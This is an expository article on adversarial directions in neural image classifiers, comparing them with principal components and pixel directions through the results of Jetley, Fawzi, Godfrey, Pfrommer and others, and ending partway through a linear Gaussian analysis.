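# Adversarial directions as a probe of what neural networks learn

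## The three kinds of direction being compared

An adversarial direction is a direction in which a small change to an input moves a neural network's output far more than most changes of the same size. Researchers have studied such directions mostly in image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "frog" or "ship". A change too faint for a person to notice can give a different class the highest score. Attackers can exploit this weakness, but adversarial directions can also help researchers find out what a network has learned, because they show which patterns in the input most affect the output. How much they add depends on what could be learned from the images alone, so the comparison includes two simpler sets of directions: the principal components of the images, along which the images vary most, and the individual pixels.

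### Pixels and principal components

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection common in this research, are this size. Listed in order, the numbers form a vector, so the image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A direction in this space is also a pattern of 3,072 numbers and can be displayed as a picture. Moving an image along the direction means adding a faint copy of that pattern. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) write this as $x + s\hat d$ in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, where $\hat d$ has length one and $s$ is the size of the step. In one of their examples, adding mild diamond striping to a picture of a deer makes a network label it "frog".

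The simplest directions each change only one of an image's 3,072 values. Together they form the pixel basis, which depends only on the image format, so it is the same for every dataset and network.

Principal components are computed from the images alone, without labels or a network. If $x$ is an image with the average image subtracted, the covariance matrix $C = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ records how each pair of pixel values varies together. The variance of the images along a unit direction $v$ is $v^\top C v$. The first principal component is the $v$ that maximizes this variance, and each later component maximizes it among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. These are the eigenvectors of $C$, in decreasing order of their eigenvalues. Because the order depends only on variance, a direction that separates cats from dogs could appear anywhere in it. *A Robust Optimization Approach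 to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) notes a defining property: solving for one more component leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so "the top 50 components" has a fixed meaning.

Singular value decomposition also finds these directions, and it works on any collection of vectors. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix $A$, the decomposition is $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in image space, and the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure how much the vectors lie along each. When the rows are images with the average subtracted, the columns of $V$ are the principal components. For adversarial perturbations, the first columns are the directions that the perturbations have most in common.

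Subspace projection keeps the part of an image $x$ that lies along a chosen set of directions and deletes the rest. It replaces $x$ with $QQ^\top x$, where the columns of the matrix $Q$ are the $k$ chosen directions, which are perpendicular and have unit length.

Natural images occupy very little of the space of possible images. Choosing 3,072 pixel values at random almost always gives static, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. The data manifold is the low-dimensional set near which natural inputs lie. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that image distributions become more peaked as resolution rises. Because training inputs lie near the manifold, training constrains a network's output there and leaves it much freer elsewhere. A step along a leading principal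 component resembles a change that occurs between real photographs, while a step along an adversarial direction may or may not resemble one.

### The input gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number $L$ that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. To find an adversarial direction one holds the weights fixed and varies the image instead. The input gradient $g = \nabla_x L$ lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 input values. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by about $g\cdot\delta$, and the best perturbation follows in one line:

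$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|g\|_2,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

The first maximum limits the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of $\delta$. The dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they are parallel, so the best step is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, along the gradient. The second limits the maximum norm, the largest change to any single value. Each value can then move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so the best step is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that both steps fall short of the true optimum by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$.

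Such a small change has such a large effect mostly because it adds up over many input values. Suppose every derivative has the same size $m$. Moving each of the 3,072 values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative raises the loss by $3072\,\varepsilon m$. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is about $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon m$, or $55\,\varepsilon m$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial examples on this kind of sum, in which the effect grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays tiny.

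The choice of norm matters for the comparison with pixels. Rotating the axes of the space does not change Euclidean length, so a limit on it favours no coordinate system. A limit on the maximum norm restricts the change to each pixel value, so the direction found depends on the pixel basis.

### FGSM, DeepFool and projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the second of the two steps above, adding $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ to the image. For logistic regression, a classifier that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve, this is exactly the most damaging perturbation the limit allows. For deep networks it is an effective approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to raise a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, whose values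 had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the most damaging one of a set size. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between two classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of inputs where their scores are equal, $f_i(x)=f_j(x)$. If the difference between the scores, $f$, were a linear function with weights $w$, the shortest route to the boundary would be the perpendicular, $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replace the network with its linear approximation at the current point, step to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeat until the label changes. An overshoot of 2% carries the image across the boundary. The procedure does not guarantee the shortest perturbation, but for GoogLeNet,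 an image classifier, the perturbations it found averaged 0.19% of the length of the image, against 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that gap arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured Euclidean length, which FGSM does not minimise, and gave FGSM one step size for all images.

Projected gradient descent repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size $\alpha$. After each step it moves the image back inside the permitted region around the original whenever it has strayed outside:

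$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ the return to the nearest allowed point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the procedure from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image. The final losses were nearly the same every time. The perturbations were not: the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Some even had a negative product with the gradient at the original image, and the match with the gradient weakened as the permitted size grew.

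An image has many adversarial directions, and the gradient describes them well only for small steps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms closely track a network's vulnerability, but that result concerns how much damage an attack does, which the gradient can predict better than it predicts the direction. Paiton and colleagues collect several directions. They search for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. This gives an ordered list to compare with an ordered list of principal components.

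The right singular vectors of a network's Jacobian matrix $J$, which holds one input gradient per output, form another ordered list of directions. The leading vectors are the pixel patterns that change the outputs most as a group. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applies this method to networks that predict brain responses to images. It uses the vectors to probe local sensitivity and warns that they may poorly predict the strength of larger attacks where the network is strongly nonlinear.

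The same attacks serve to make networks less sensitive. In adversarial training, the network learns from perturbed images, with weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training against it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order, adding such perturbed images to the training data amounts to penalizing the size of the input gradient. Consistent with this, Paiton and colleagues measured decision boundaries that were flatter and farther from the images after adversarial training. Since the same architecture and the same photographs can produce different boundaries, adversarial directions cannot be a property of the photographs alone.

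### Two meanings of "feature"

Whether these directions reflect what a network has learned depends on what one counts as a feature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A function that measures how "furry" an image is qualifies. So does a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

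$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such features, because using any feature that correlates with the label can lower the loss.

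For example, let $f$ be an image's position along one unit direction, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the images along that direction. A perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ can lower $y\cdot f$ by up to $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so a feature with correlation $\rho$ keeps a correlation of $\rho-\varepsilon/\sigma$ in the worst case. Two such features with $\rho=0.5$ predict equally well on unperturbed images, but a perturbation with $\varepsilon=1$ affects them differently if their $\sigma$ differs. If the images are widely spread along the direction, with $\sigma=4$, the correlation falls to 0.25. If $\sigma=1$, it falls to $-0.5$, and the feature is now correlated with the wrong class.

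Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition of a non-robust feature is looser than the intuition behind it, because it includes features that combine a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. They argue that their experiments rule out this case, because a classifier trained on such combinations would not have worked on new images.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use the word "feature" for something inside the network. A layer turns each input into a list of activations, one per neuron, which is a point in that layer's activation space. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described features as directions in this space, meaning linear combinations of neurons. Single neurons had proved awkward units because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues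 (2022) adopted the same picture but considered three working definitions of a feature and did not commit firmly to any. Usage is still unsettled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions, elements of a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit as things called features. In a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues define a feature broadly as a geometric structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

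The two meanings fit together. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the activations of a layer as a sum over features,

$$a(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction inside the layer and $f_i(x)$ is a number measuring how strongly the feature is present in input $x$. The number is a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, apart from the scaling, and the direction is a feature in the interpretability sense. "Furriness" even turns up on both sides: *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it as an example of an internal direction.

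Neither of these is a direction in image space. Elhage and colleagues note that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, so no single pixel pattern stands for "furry" in every picture. But one can compute the gradient $\nabla_x f_i(x)$, which is the direction of change to a given image that increases the feature fastest. An adversarial direction for the loss combines many such gradients, each weighted according to how the later layers use the feature. It therefore provides evidence about features only at one image, with their contributions mixed together.

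### What it means for one set of directions to outperform another

When researchers report that adversarial directions do better than principal components or pixels, they may mean any of three things.

One way to compare directions is by how small a push along each changes the output. Jetley and colleagues measured this by confining DeepFool to a chosen subspace and recording how large the perturbations had to be. An adversarial direction does best on this measure almost by definition at the image it was computed for, because the search selected it for that property. The result becomes informative when directions computed from some images are tested on others, or when gradients are averaged over a whole dataset.

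Another test is how much accuracy survives projection. One projects every image onto, say, 100 directions, feeds the results to the trained network and counts the correct labels. The variation of the images now matters as well as the sensitivity of the network, because a direction along which all images have the same value cannot help to tell them apart. Adversarial directions still have an advantage, because they are derived from the network being tested, while principal components are computed without it. Removing a pattern that the network does not respond to does not reduce its accuracy, however prominent the pattern is in the images.

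The third test is whether another model can learn the classes from the directions. Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on images whose only systematic link to their labels was an adversarial perturbation, and the classifiers then recognised ordinary images. This test comes closest to testing the data itself, because the directions come from a different model than the one that learns from them.

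A set of directions can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a network responds strongly to a pattern that hardly varies among real images, a short push along that pattern changes the label, but projection onto it preserves almost nothing. A pattern may also carry class information that the first network doesn't use, in which case only a test with a second model would show that the pattern is useful.

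All three measures address whether an adversarial direction reflects the data, the function the network has learned, or both. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that most standard architectures already have large input gradients at initialisation, and that their vulnerability at that stage grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Adversarial directions can therefore exist before the network has seen any data. The retraining result of Ilyas and colleagues indicates that a trained network's adversarial directions carry information about the classes. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns whether sensitive directions exist and the second concerns which ones a trained network ends up with.

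"The data" includes the labels as well as the variation that principal components describe. A faint pattern that predicts the label would rank low among the components but be very useful to a classifier. If adversarial directions were only modes of variation, one could recover them from the images without training anything. If they also came from the labels, separate networks trained on the same labelled images should tend to share them. Directions that changed with every new set of starting weights, and that a second model could learn nothing from, would be specific to the individual network.

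## Projection tests on trained classifiers

A network may classify ordinary images using the same directions along which it is easiest to fool. If so, it should still label images correctly after a projection that keeps only those directions. Jetley and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Each was trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, or ImageNet (a far larger collection of photographs).

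### Directions from curved decision boundaries

Jetley and colleagues began by looking for directions in which the decision boundary bends. Take one target class $j$, such as "frog". For every image $s$ that the network puts in some other class $i$, DeepFool finds a nearby point $s_0$ on the boundary between $i$ and $j$. At that point one computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the two class scores. It records how the difference curves in every direction. The average over a dataset of $N$ images is

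$$\bar H_j=\frac1N\sum_{s}P_s\,\big[\nabla^2(f_j-f_i)(s_0)\big]\,P_s ,$$

where $P_s$ removes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The eigenvectors of $\bar H_j$ are perpendicular directions in image space, and each eigenvalue measures the average curvature along its eigenvector. Repeating this for each class gives ten sets of directions for CIFAR-10, which is simpler than treating all 45 pairs of classes separately.

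If an eigenvalue is large and positive, a step either way along its direction raises the target class's score relative to the original class's, and a long enough step moves the image into the target class. If the eigenvalue is large and negative, steps either way push images out of the target class. Along most directions the eigenvalue is close to zero and a step has little effect. The networks in these experiments are piecewise linear, so their exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Jetley and colleagues computed the curvature numerically, which in effect measures a smoothed version of the boundary.

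Averaging over images makes sense only if different images share the same curved directions. To check this, Jetley and colleagues moved many images along one fixed direction and plotted a class score for each. The curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height, so the effect of the direction depended little on the image. In one example, either adding or subtracting a pattern of faint gashes made the classifier label birds as frogs. Moving a truck image along the flattest direction for "automobile" left its score almost unchanged.

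One proposed explanation for the symmetry is that the sign of the contrast varies in natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have opposite contrast but the same label, so a useful detector often has to ignore the sign. In MNIST the sign is fixed, and networks trained on it did not always respond symmetrically.

### Accuracy on projected images

Jetley and colleagues kept $d$ directions per class, merged them into one orthogonal basis and projected every image onto it. They then fed the projected images to the unchanged network, increasing $d$ until the basis spanned the whole space. With ten classes and $d=20$, the basis has at most 200 directions out of 3,072.

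Accuracy rose quickly when the projections started with the most curved directions. In many cases, relatively few of them almost entirely determined the network's decisions, and the sign of the curvature made little difference. Starting with the flattest directions gave much lower accuracy for the same $d$.

Along the most curved directions, accuracy was nearly identical on training and test images. The two differed only when less curved directions were included. Overfitting therefore showed up mostly in directions where the networks were less vulnerable, which is evidence against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they have memorised quirks of the training images.

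Jetley and colleagues also measured what share of the length of different perturbations lay in each subspace. They tested perturbations from DeepFool and FGSM, universal perturbations (single perturbations that each change the output on many images), and saliency maps, which display the gradient of a class score as a picture. In every case the share followed the same pattern as accuracy, and the subspaces that preserved the labels also contained most of the length.

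The test compared the most curved directions only with the flattest, not with the images' principal components or individual pixels. Flat directions are a weak baseline because the method selects them for having the least effect on the network, so almost any other set of directions would probably do better. The result establishes that a small part of image space accounts for most of what these networks do, but it doesn't show how adversarial directions compare with principal components.

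### Directions from stacked perturbations

Second derivatives turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose a class score varies along some direction as $\tfrac12 c s^2$, where $s$ is the image's position along it and $c$ is the curvature. The slope is then $cs$, so a strongly curved direction also produces large gradients at every image where $s$ is not close to zero. Gradients from many images should therefore reveal roughly the same directions as second derivatives.

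Jetley and colleagues computed a DeepFool perturbation for each image, stacked the perturbations as the rows of a matrix and took its singular value decomposition. Projecting images onto the leading singular vectors reproduced the accuracy trend for the most curved directions, and starting instead from the vectors with the smallest singular values reproduced the trend for the flattest. For ImageNet they ran out of memory at full resolution, so they shrank the perturbations to 100 or 120 pixels a side. Accuracy then levelled off at the network's accuracy on images shrunk to the same size.

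They went on to confine DeepFool to each subspace by projecting the gradients onto it before every step. For a locally linear boundary, the effect on the length of the perturbation is easy to work out. Let $w$ be the gradient of the score difference $f$, and let $\Pi w$ be the part of it inside the subspace. The shortest confined perturbation is

$$\delta=-\,\frac{f(x)\,\Pi w}{\|\Pi w\|_2^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|\Pi w\|_2}{\|w\|_2}.$$

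If the gradient's projection onto the subspace is half as long as the gradient, the attack needs a perturbation twice as long. Consistent with this, the measurements showed that short perturbations were enough in the subspaces that preserved accuracy, while attacks in the other subspaces needed longer ones.

For MNIST and the CIFAR datasets, the confined perturbations became shorter as the projected images became longer. This is partly automatic, because each larger subspace contains the smaller ones, so adding directions can only lengthen the projected image and help the attacker find a shorter perturbation. The result also doesn't rule out that images vary a good deal along the leading perturbation directions. If they do, projecting onto principal components might have preserved accuracy equally well.

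### Downsampling as a defence

If networks are vulnerable along the directions they use, a defence that deletes some of those directions should reduce accuracy and leave the network vulnerable along the rest. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier that takes images 227 pixels a side. They added a step that shrinks each image and enlarges it to its original size, which removes fine detail. They used DeepFool to compute perturbations for the network without this step, then tested them on the network with the step, at their original length and at several multiples of that length. The fooling rate is the percentage of 2,000 test images whose label differs from the one the network gave the original image.

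| Pixels a side after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | Twice the length | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

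Shrinking the images to 200 pixels lowers the fooling rate from 100% to 32.75% and reduces accuracy by only two points. But DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so removing even a small part of the perturbation can return an image to its original label. Lengthening the perturbations restored most of their effect. At 100 pixels, perturbations of ten times the original length fooled the network on 88.3% of images, and they were still only about 1.5% as long as the images. Some of these label changes may be due to the shrinking alone, since the fooling rate counts any change from the original label. That would also explain why the fooling rate at the original length rises as the images get smaller.

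An attacker who knows about the defence does not need such long perturbations. Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to the span of the shrunken perturbations and found that it worked as well against the modified network as the ordinary attack had against the original. This is good evidence that the network stays vulnerable along whatever directions it still uses. It is weaker evidence about how those directions compare with others, because shrinking removes the same fine detail from every image regardless of what the network has learned.

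### How little of the curved subspace separates two images

The year before, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) had made a comparison closer to principal components in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. They computed the directions in which the boundary curved most near 100 training images and combined them by singular value decomposition. They then measured curvature along the resulting directions near 1,000 validation images not used in the calculation. The boundary was still far more curved along the leading directions than along random ones. Displayed as pictures, the leading directions looked like small, localised patches of stripes.

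Fawzi and colleagues kept the first 200 shared directions for each of two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), and measured how much of various vectors lay in the subspace those directions span. A value of 1 means that the vector lies entirely in the subspace.

| Vector | Share of length, LeNet | Share of length, NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
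| Spatial gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two random images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The value for random noise is what geometry predicts, since 200 out of 3,072 dimensions should contain about $\sqrt{200/3072}\approx0.26$ of a random vector's length. Adversarial perturbations are much more concentrated in the subspace. The squares of these shares are easier to interpret because they add up to one over the whole space. For LeNet, the subspace holds 41% of an adversarial perturbation's squared length, over six times the random share, and the other 59% lies outside it.

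The difference between two images has only about 1% of its squared length in the shared curved subspace, well below the 6.5% expected by chance. The average squared difference between two random images along a direction is twice the variance along that direction, so the leading principal components contain most of the difference between images. The curved directions therefore can't be the first 200 principal components.

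To check that the subspace mattered to the networks' behaviour, Fawzi and colleagues compared noise inside it with equally strong noise outside it. The noise inside changed LeNet's labels much more often. In separate tests on ImageNet networks, random mixtures of two images from the same predicted class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, so a large change from one real image towards another can affect the label less than a tiny adversarial change.

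Together with Jetley and colleagues' projection results, this suggests that networks base much of their classification on patterns that account for little of the variation among images. The inference is not conclusive, because the two papers built their subspaces differently. Fawzi and colleagues did not report accuracy on images projected onto their 200 directions.

### Random pixels and random subspaces

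Random directions make a fairer baseline than flat ones because nobody has selected them for having no effect. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) restricted projected gradient descent to random subspaces of the input, drawing a new subspace for every image. In some runs, the attack could change only randomly selected input values, which tests the pixel basis. In others, it could move only along randomly oriented perpendicular directions.

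The attack tolerated severe restrictions. Against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values, success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues found that success depended on the size limit $\varepsilon$ and the number of available dimensions $k$, out of $n$, almost entirely through one quantity:

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

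where $p$ identifies the norm that limits the perturbation. For the maximum norm $q=1$, so an attacker with a tenth of the input values needs ten times the budget to do as well. For Euclidean length $q=2$, and the factor is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The rule also held for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It partly broke down for $p=1$, which limits the sum of the absolute changes.

A linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ is enough to derive the rule. The smallest change to the chosen inputs alone that reaches the boundary has size $|f(x)|/\|w_V\|_q$, where $w_V$ lists the weights of those inputs. If $k$ of the $n$ inputs are chosen at random, their weights contribute on average a fraction $k/n$ of the sum $\sum_i|w_i|^q$. Hence $\|w_V\|_q$ is about $(k/n)^{1/q}\|w\|_q$, and the required budget grows by a factor of about $(n/k)^{1/q}$.

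The rule gives a baseline for judging carefully chosen subspaces. By the linear formula, an attack confined to 200 random directions of a CIFAR-10 image needs a perturbation about 3.9 times as long as an unrestricted one. In the curved subspace that Fawzi and colleagues found for LeNet, which holds 0.64 of the perturbation's length, the factor would be about 1.6. Choosing the directions well therefore shortens the required perturbation by more than half, although attacks on random pixels can still do considerable harm.

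Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that alignment with the gradient accounts for this kind of advantage. They considered classifiers with two classes and defined the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of images in one class that a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ inside the subspace can carry into the other. Suppose the subspace contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the gradient's length for all but a fraction $\delta$ of images, and the gradient exceeds some minimum length for all but a fraction $\gamma$. If the gradient changes smoothly and $\varepsilon$ is not too large, then

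$$\text{fooling rate}\ \ge\ P\big(m(x)\le \alpha\varepsilon/2\big)-\delta-\gamma,\qquad m(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

Here $m(x)$ is a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. A random subspace has $\alpha\approx\sqrt{k/n}$. The leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the gradient directions do better if a few eigenvalues dominate. The bound has no separate term for the variance of the images along the subspace.

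### Tests with principal components

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a network through principal components that carry almost no variance. On CIFAR-10, the first 620 components hold 99% of the variance, so the attack used only the other 2,452. It succeeded about as often as an unrestricted attack, but needed a perturbation limit roughly four times as large in the maximum norm. Random noise of the same size was much less effective.

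Perturbations along directions that look unimportant in the data can thus still fool a network, but the network is more sensitive to other directions. The attack could use 80% of the dimensions, and for a random 80% of the input values, the rule of Godfrey and colleagues would predict a budget only 1.25 times as large. The observed factor of four suggests that this network's sensitivity was concentrated in the first 620 components. Some of the gap may instead arise because the attack had to satisfy several constraints at once, which makes the best perturbation harder to find, and because the network had trained on noisy images.

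This seems to conflict with the finding that the curved subspace contains little of the variation between images. Both results could hold if the most sensitive directions lie in the middle of the ranking, after the few components that dominate the variance but before the last few thousand. The numbers are roughly consistent with that. The last 2,452 components together hold 1% of the variance, so 200 of them would hold less than 0.1% on average, whereas the 200 curved directions hold about 1%. The networks and their training differed between the two papers, so this explanation is only plausible.

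In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) directly compared principal components with random directions in a network's hidden layers, rather than its input. They trained 20 variants of VGG, a family of convolutional classifiers, on CIFAR-10. At test time, they projected the output of every hidden layer onto either its leading principal components or the same number of mutually perpendicular random directions. Principal components preserved accuracy much better. In VGG19, keeping about 1,841 of 5,860 dimensions across all layers caused no statistically detectable change in accuracy. In VGG13, a mild projection that kept 99.9% of the variance improved accuracy by 0.17 points.

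Richter and colleagues showed that variance is a good guide to importance after a network has processed its input, but their result does not establish how good a guide it is in the raw images. Training shapes the activations in a hidden layer, so it can give a pattern that the network uses a large variance there, but it does not change the images themselves.

*Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared principal and adversarial subspaces in language models that classify text. It analyzed the final-layer features of sentences from SST-2, a two-class sentiment dataset, and the changes that adversarial word substitutions made to those features. The singular values of each set decayed rapidly, so a few directions described most of it. Projecting attacked sentences onto the principal subspace of the clean features kept accuracy high and undid part of the attack, even with very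 few dimensions. Projecting onto the adversarial subspace did not improve robustness.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the two subspaces hardly overlap, but they infer this from how the singular values decay, which is less direct than measuring the angles between the subspaces. Their defence also has the same weakness as downsampling in AlexNet, because it removed parts of perturbations made without the projection in mind, and an attacker who allowed for the projection might do better. The experiment does show that directions of high variance inside a trained network can differ from directions of adversarial change. For images, none of these papers compares adversarial directions, principal components and pixels on the same classifier.

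### How much of the advantage is built in

Suppose somebody ran that comparison and adversarial directions preserved more accuracy than principal components. The result would be partly a foregone conclusion. A reviewer of the paper by Jetley and colleagues for the 2018 NeurIPS conference remarked that the link between adversarial and discriminative directions is what one finds in linear classifiers. Take $f(x)=w\cdot x$, whose adversarial direction is $\hat w=w/\|w\|_2$. Projecting an image onto this one direction gives

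$$w\cdot(\hat w\hat w^\top x)=w\cdot x ,$$

so every prediction stays exactly the same. This holds if training produced $w$, and it holds equally if $w$ is random and the classifier is useless. With ten classes, nine directions are enough, because only differences between class scores affect the label. Principal components would usually need more than nine directions to match this.

The real discovery in the projection tests is that a small set of fixed directions works for thousands of images. This was not guaranteed, because deep networks are nonlinear and their gradients change from image to image. However, the outcome of the comparison with directions computed without the network is built into the tests. Several controls could remove this built-in effect to different degrees.

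Testing on held-out images is the weakest control, and the results hold up under it. Training and test accuracies are nearly identical, and the result of Fawzi and colleagues holds on 1,000 unseen images. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the leading eigenvector of the gradient covariance from 1,000 images and applied it to a separate test set, where the fooling rate also rose rapidly with the size of the perturbation. But each experiment uses the same network throughout, so these tests can't rule out that the results reflect peculiarities of that network.

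An untrained network provides another control. Dohmatob and colleagues found that networks with random weights also have a dominant gradient direction, which fooled those networks on new inputs. Sensitive directions that many images share therefore need not be learned. For a projection test, one could compute adversarial directions from an untrained copy of the network, project images onto them, and give the projected images to the trained network. If its accuracy were as high as with its own adversarial directions, the architecture would be enough to explain the result.

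Testing on a second network would address the circularity more directly. The test would take adversarial directions from network A, use them to project the images, and measure the accuracy of network B, which has different starting weights or a different architecture. The comparison with principal components would then be fairer, because neither set of directions would come from B. Jetley and colleagues did not run this test. Their downsampling experiment moved perturbations only between a network and the same network with a resizing step in front. Even if adversarial directions did better than principal components on B, the result might reflect sensitivities that similar architectures share and that have little to do with the data.

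The most demanding control is to retrain a classifier on the projected images. A frozen network can fail on these images even if they retain the information needed to classify them, because they look unlike anything in its training set. Retraining removes this mismatch and measures what a classifier can still learn from the remaining directions.

Pfrommer and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on CIFAR-10 images projected onto the dataset's first 450 principal components. They averaged its predictions over noisy copies of each image, a technique called randomized smoothing that allows provable guarantees of robustness. Accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for the equivalent classifier without projection. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy was 91.4% with 150 components and 92.6% without projection.

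These figures suggest that accuracy and vulnerability are partly separable. The projection made the classifier immune to any perturbation confined to the discarded components and lowered its accuracy by one or two points, so a network can be vulnerable along directions that it barely needs. Within the retained components, however, Pfrommer and colleagues could guarantee an unchanged label only over a distance similar to that of ordinary smoothing. This agrees with the argument of Jetley and colleagues that a network remains open to attack along the directions it still uses.

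Classifiers retrained on 450 principal components already come within two points of full accuracy, so any advantage of adversarial directions would have to appear with far fewer directions, perhaps a few dozen. A fair test would train a new classifier for each set of directions, compare equal numbers of adversarial directions, principal components and pixels, and take the adversarial directions from a network not otherwise used in the test.

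## Theory: sensitivity and variance in linear models

A linear classifier has the same adversarial direction at every image, so we can write that direction as a formula and compare it exactly with the principal components. For two Gaussian classes, the formula explains how a classifier can be most sensitive to a pattern that accounts for little of the variation among images.

### The best classifier for two Gaussian classes

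Take two equally common classes with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, and suppose that the images of each class scatter around their mean with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The difference between the class means is $\Delta=2\mu$. The most accurate classifier chooses the class under which an image is more probable, so it needs only the sign of

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +)}{p(x\mid -)}=\tfrac12(x+\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x+\mu)-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)=\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x .$$

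The terms quadratic in $x$ cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of pixel values with weights $w=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. The adversarial direction is therefore $w/\|w\|_2$.

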